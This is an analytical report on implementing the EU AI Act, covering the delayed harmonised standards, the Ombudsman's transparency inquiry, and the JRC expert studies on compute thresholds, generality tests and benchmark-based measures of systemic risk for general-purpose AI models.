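In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed. As of October 2026, all but the quality management standard were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

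In 2024 the JRC reported that the committees were finding it hard to agree on what new standards should cover. In February 2025 officials from DG CNECT and the JRC reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. The JRC had given advice on most of these points four months earlier.

Without a change in the law, the first high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026, before most of the standards were ready. In 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to postpone the deadlines, partly because the standards were late. The amendments were part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament approved the changes in mid-June 2026, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green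 light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including decisions on public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in products that already need an outside safety check have been delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the amendment only provided more time. JTC 21 did need more time to write the standards, but it is uncertain whether it now has enough, because developers also need time to apply a standard once it exists. For that reason, the JRC wanted in 2024 to see the standards published well before the rules took effect.

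The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### Private bodies and fundamental rights

Gornet and Maxwell have criticised the Act for letting private bodies settle questions of fundamental rights. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Citing a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice, it argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public should therefore know who writes them. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry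 that September and asked how the Commission monitored the drafting (Anjinho, 2025).

The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the public's right to read the law does not extend to drafts and minutes. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The complainant had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, but the Commission said the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude companies that make AI, and with them much of the necessary expertise.

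The Commission addressed the balance of JTC 21's membership by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also noted that an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management.

The argument about legal status explains why people have no automatic right to read the drafts, but it does not address the complaint about who makes the choices. By the time the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, the experts have decided what developers must measure. The Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Yet a rule on whether developers must count wrongful refusals separately is technical and also affects people's rights. The public enquiry and the Commission's power to reject a standard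 are real checks, but they come late.

The figures on the balance of experts are also hard to verify. JTC 21's online platform identifies experts only by the national body that appointed them, so even the officials with access cannot use it to check the experts' employers. The "independents" could include consultants with industry clients.

Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But she wanted more openness about the standards work, as the title of the Ombudsman's announcement two days later shows, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

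### The JRC's part in the work

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes the JRC's role in standardisation in more detail than any public account describes its role in the negotiations. DG CNECT worked with the JRC to monitor JTC 21, where CEN and CENELEC treated JRC representatives as an institutional stakeholder. Commission representatives attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft the standards. The reply describes the JRC's monitoring in the past tense, and the seven officials registered as observers at the time all came from DG CNECT, although a few JRC staff still had access to the committee's files.

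JRC experts also helped to assess the drafts, and were among the dozen or so officials who carried out the February 2025 review. For the final assessments, the Commission has decided to rely on its own staff instead of the outside consultants it can use, and the AI Office can call on the JRC for help. The Commission wrote its reply before EN 18286 was ready, so the reply cannot show whether JRC experts helped to assess the one standard that now has legal effect.

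The JRC's influence on the content of the standards is harder to judge. Its researchers suggested additions in 2023, and the 2025 review described the drafts' shortcomings for JTC 21. Comparing successive drafts could show whether the experts followed this advice, but CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential.

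## General-purpose AI models and the AI Office, 2023 to 2026

The JRC's work on general-purpose AI models is easier to follow than its work on standards because the advice it collected is public. The rules for these models, which legislators added during the negotiations, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

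Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose AI model in the stricter category of models with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. It does not explain in detail how to count those operations or how to test whether a model is general-purpose.

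### From an internal study to a pool of experts

After the political agreement of December 2023, the JRC began an internal study of the parts of the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models that were likely to need clarification. Two outside experts took part. The resulting 2024 report, by Hernández-Orallo, Sevilla, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, gave preliminary views on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk. It defined "AI model", a term the Act does not define, as a representation of something, which people use to draw inferences from inputs and produce outputs. It also concluded that more scientific work was needed.

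The JRC then set up a pool of 15 outside experts, which it ran with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. The experts wrote six studies, which the JRC announced on 14 October 2025. The JRC's editors warn readers to treat the recommendations as the authors' opinions, not as the position of the Commission or the editors. However, the AI Office was closely involved, and its staff commented on at least one draft. Two people who had worked on the internal study also contributed, with Sevilla co-writing one of the six studies and Hernández-Orallo co-writing two.

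### Counting training compute

Sevilla's study dealt with the 10²⁵ figure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues argue that training compute is the best available early sign of what a model can do. More compute has usually produced more capable models, developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model.

There are two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they reached. The parameter-based method counts the operations needed for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, an adjustable number inside the model. Working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more, so total compute is roughly 6 × parameters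 × training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6% more. The hardware method also gives a plausible result. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, training would take about 67 days, which is within the usual range of two to four months for such runs.

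The two methods do not always agree so well. Across 23 pairs of estimates, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both figures and would use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model crossed the threshold. A large gap between the two could reveal a mistake or under-reporting, but a provider that falsified both sets of inputs consistently could still escape detection.

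Deciding which operations to count is harder. Erben and colleagues include calculations that directly update the finished model's parameters or produce training material specific to that model. They leave out abandoned experiments and the computation used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. The second exclusion is difficult to reconcile with the Act, because Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model before release. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it.

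### The case for raising the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is almost four times the current threshold, would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

Their main reason is that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would like the AI Office to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because it can examine only a limited number thoroughly. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. The size of the increase is very uncertain, and the study's projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

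The wording of the EU AI Act gives this argument some support. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model that was among the best in 2023 may be ordinary two years later. Under Recital 111, the threshold should also change over time.

But the recital lists better algorithms as one reason to change the threshold, and they are a reason to lower it, since developers can now reach the same capabilities with less compute. Developers can also improve an existing model with little additional compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that strengthened its reasoning. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. That is a weaker safeguard, because providers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, whereas the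 AI Office would have to find those below it.

The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to identify the newest and largest models or every model that has reached a given level of ability. Erben and colleagues leave that question open and admit there is no clear answer on where the limit should be. Their figure of 10²⁶ is therefore mostly a judgement about how much work a regulator can handle rather than a finding about where systemic risk begins.

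### Testing whether a model is general-purpose

Under the rough guide in Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead propose categorising models by testing what they can do.

They began with 14 abilities, drawn partly from psychologists' theories of human intelligence, and selected four domains:

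- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues recommend ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 test questions. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability a question demands. A tested model's score in a domain is the level of difficulty at which it answers half the questions correctly. If it solves most reasoning questions at level 3, half at level 4 and few at level 5, it scores 4 for reasoning. The average of its domain scores gives a single measure of its generality.

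Burden and colleagues also want to tie the scale to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3. This would be difficult at the scale's upper end, where researchers might have to test 100,000 people to find one who succeeded.

The study gives scores for 15 models, six of which appear here with the result at three possible cut-offs.

| Model | Average score | Cut-off of 3.0 | Cut-off of 3.75 | Cut-off of 4.0 |
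|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The ability test is much stricter than Recital 98. Llama-3.2-1B has about a billion parameters, roughly the recital's threshold for general-purpose models, but it falls far short of even the lowest cut-off in the table. The 11-billion-parameter version, which scores 2.63, also falls far short.

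Burden and colleagues say that a cut-off of 4.0 seems to capture models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But in their own results, GPT-4o scores 3.90 on the ordinary average, and 3.87 and 3.84 on two other averages that penalise weak domains more heavily. It therefore misses the cut-off on all three, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 passes.

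A cut-off of 4.0 would exclude Llama 3.1 405B from the general-purpose category. The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk because of its training compute, but only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk, so neither set of rules would apply to it. Burden and colleagues do not recommend a cut-off and leave the choice to the authorities.

### Measuring high-impact capabilities

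Another group of experts from the pool looked for a way to identify high-impact capabilities directly. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH level 5 has hard math problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

The experts combined the results with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 69% of the variation in the results, and the experts treated it as a measure of general capability. To calculate a model's score, they multiplied its share of correct answers on each benchmark by a weight, added the four products and subtracted 5.25. GPT-4o's results work out as follows:

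| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's correct answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 73.5% | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 43.9% | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 47.6% | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90.2% | 1.79 |

The four products add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's score is about 0.98. The experts report 0.99 because they used unrounded weights. They chose GPT-4o as the borderline model for their example, so any model that scored at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, so it would not.

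DeepSeek-R1 did far worse. Its test results of 49.9%, 7.1%, 26.5% and 22.6% gave it a score of −2.66, below even Meta's much older Llama-2-7B. DeepSeek's V3 model scored 1.83 on the same tests. R1 scored so low because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The experts recognised the problem and described the exercise as a proof of concept.

The error matters because a provider could produce the same result on purpose by restricting its model too tightly during testing. The experts also proposed a procedure to reduce testing by exempting any model that scored under 65% on MMLU-Pro from further tests, and R1 would have been exempt. To prevent providers from deliberately lowering scores, they recommended exact test instructions and said that the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator got better performance with the same methods.

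They also removed each benchmark in turn to check whether the ranking depended on any one of them, and it changed little. But this test cannot detect bad data. Llama-2-7B's score of 73.3% on MATH level 5, well above GPT-4o's, is hard to believe because the model scored only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models get nearly everything right. In the experts' data, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5. The experts thought HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro might soon have the same problem. Scores also become unreliable when test questions leak into a model's training data, so the experts suggested that the authorities might include private benchmarks. They recommended updating the tests, the threshold and the borderline model every six months.

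### Modified models, safety tests and reach

One of the remaining studies examines when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. Its preferred method is to compare scores in the four domains before and after the change and add up the absolute differences. If two scores rose by 0.3 and a third fell by 0.2, the total change would be 0.8. Regulators could use an indicator that is easier to measure, such as the compute used for the modification, but only after experiments had shown that it predicted changes in behaviour. Some methods alter a model far more efficiently than others, and removing a skill is easier than adding one. The study sets no limit for either measure.

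Vanschoren, who wrote the study on safety benchmarks, argues that a capable model is not necessarily dangerous and that a less capable one may still help someone carry out a cyberattack. He would classify models on both their general capabilities and their tendency to cause particular harms. To limit costs, he would give most models only an initial screening and reserve the more expensive safety tests for capable models and those intended for high-risk uses. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of human control are at an early stage, so this approach could not yet reliably classify models across all the main risks.

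*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), which Fernández Llorca, Noroozian and Gómez edited for the JRC, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A political or cultural bias that hardly matters in one conversation could influence public opinion across millions. The study proposes that companies offering models to many users report monthly user numbers, which the authorities would add up for each model. This is practical, since most companies probably have the figures already. The legal argument is less secure, because the Act treats reach as relevant to systemic risk but defines that risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but fairly weak model would not have.

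### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July, almost three months before the six studies. The Commission says it took account of advice from the JRC's expert pool, along with a public consultation and other experts. This acknowledges the JRC's contribution much more clearly than the guidelines on the definition of an AI system did, but it does not show which passages the pool's advice changed.

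The Commission chose to identify general-purpose models by training compute instead of an ability test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its consultation that spring. It raised the threshold after deciding that some of the smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

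The new figure of 10²³ FLOP follows Recital 98, since the Commission considers it typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, such a model would reach this figure after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission preferred compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and it thought a precise list of required capabilities was not feasible.

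A model's abilities still matter in exceptional cases. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below the threshold can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission gives examples but no test for deciding borderline cases, which Burden and colleagues had tried to supply. It says it may consider benchmarks in future.

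For systemic risk, the guidelines use the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, not the 10²⁶ that Erben and colleagues recommended. The Commission could not have changed the threshold through the guidelines, because it is set in the Act and the guidelines are not binding.

The guidelines match the experts' work most closely in the annex on estimating compute. Its hardware-based and "architecture-based" approaches correspond to the two methods that Erben and colleagues describe. The pool may well have helped with this part, but researchers already used both methods, and Erben and colleagues note that their approach largely agrees with guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The experts had proposed ways to measure a change but no threshold, so the Commission had to set one itself.
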